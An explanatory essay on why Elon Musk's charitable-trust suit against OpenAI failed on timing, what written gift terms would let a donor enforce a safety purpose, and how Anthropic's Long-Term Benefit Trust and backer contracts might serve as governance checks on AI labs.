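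In her January order, the judge accepted that a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust. She rejected OpenAI's arguments that Musk could not, including that he had given through funds that legally owned the money once he paid it in. But to create a trust, a donor must have given for a specific purpose, such as supporting medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes. The evidence was mixed on whether Musk had attached his two terms, so she left that question for the trial.

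The jury in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI never decided whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge accepted their advisory verdict, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The cut-off was August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft, which Musk had accused of aiding the breach, won on the same ground, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

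Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, along with a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary, predicts that the appeal will depend on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

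### What a donor would need in writing

Musk had trouble with timing largely because his condition was vague. OpenAI changed in steps, with a draft investment plan in 2018, a capped-profit company in 2019, an exclusive license for Microsoft in 2020 and a $10 billion investment in 2023. He testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017, and in September 2020 he complained publicly that OpenAI had become "the opposite of open". If he had sued then, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in control. He waited until the change was clearer, and the jury found that he sued too late.

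A more precise term would have helped with both problems. If Musk and OpenAI had agreed in writing that the nonprofit would not transfer its research to any company with outside investors, the 2019 transfer would have been a clear breach with a clear date. California also allows four years to sue on a written contract but only two on an unwritten one.

The judge cited a gift to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that was drafted more carefully. The donor funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery on condition that it support basic research. If UCLA failed to meet the terms, the money would go to another medical school. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but in 2005 a California court let the donor's claim proceed. A donor to an AI lab could do the same by naming another safety research group to receive any money the lab hasn't yet spent.

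Musk's gifts had no such terms. The law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a business. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was for general support, so it would probably not have created a trust under the judge's test either.

Musk was also poorly placed to enforce a public purpose. He owns a rival lab, and the judge described the dispute as "billionaires vs. billionaires". She saw evidence that he had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company, and a donor who was willing to drop a condition will struggle to prove that it was essential. The attorneys general had no competing business and negotiated written terms in about a year, while Musk's case took 21 months to reach a verdict that did not resolve his main question.

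In Musk's case, a federal judge ruled that donors can sue over the specific purpose of a gift even if they gave through an intermediary. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but a donor with a signed agreement and a recent breach would have a much better case than Musk did.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders tried to build a check into the company so that safety would not depend on donors or investors going to court. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares that have no economic value but let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

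Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Other employees receive shares that vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take charge after that.

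The trust is in several ways better placed than an outside backer to enforce safety. It sells Anthropic no chips and its trustees have no financial stake, so it loses nothing when the company delays a model. It doesn't have to prove a breach, and it keeps its power after the last payment. The directors it elects can demand internal documents that a backer might never see. Kolter's committee obtained delays at OpenAI, which suggests that a body inside a lab can use such power without a crisis.

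Critics doubt that the trust would use its power for safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, which could mean it would respond to a dishonest chief executive but not to a rushed safety test. The trust also has to act through directors who must balance the public benefit against profit. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are barred from considering profits in safety decisions, and two attorneys general can take the company to court if the directors break this rule.

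Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue over the balancing duty. They would probably lose, since the law protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it.

Anthropic's employees might use their votes to defend a cautious board or to oppose it. Many joined because of the company's concern for safety, but they also own shares that a long delay could make less valuable. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned.

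Replacing directors, like cutting off all of a lab's chips, is a drastic response to a single skipped test. The trust would be more credible if it had a smaller power, such as the right to delay one model, which OpenAI's committee has.

A body inside the lab is probably better than a backer at judging whether a model is ready. It is less reliable at holding the lab to promises that its leaders no longer want to keep, because those leaders may be able to change the body's powers. Anthropic's trust already existed when the company dropped its promise to pause training, though the trustees may have agreed with the change.

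A backer could use its contract to protect a lab's internal safety committee or trust. The contract might require the lab to give 21 days' notice before reducing that body's powers, and to repay part of the investment if it goes ahead without the backer's consent. The backer would then only have to show that the lab had changed its rules, which it could do from the lab's corporate documents.
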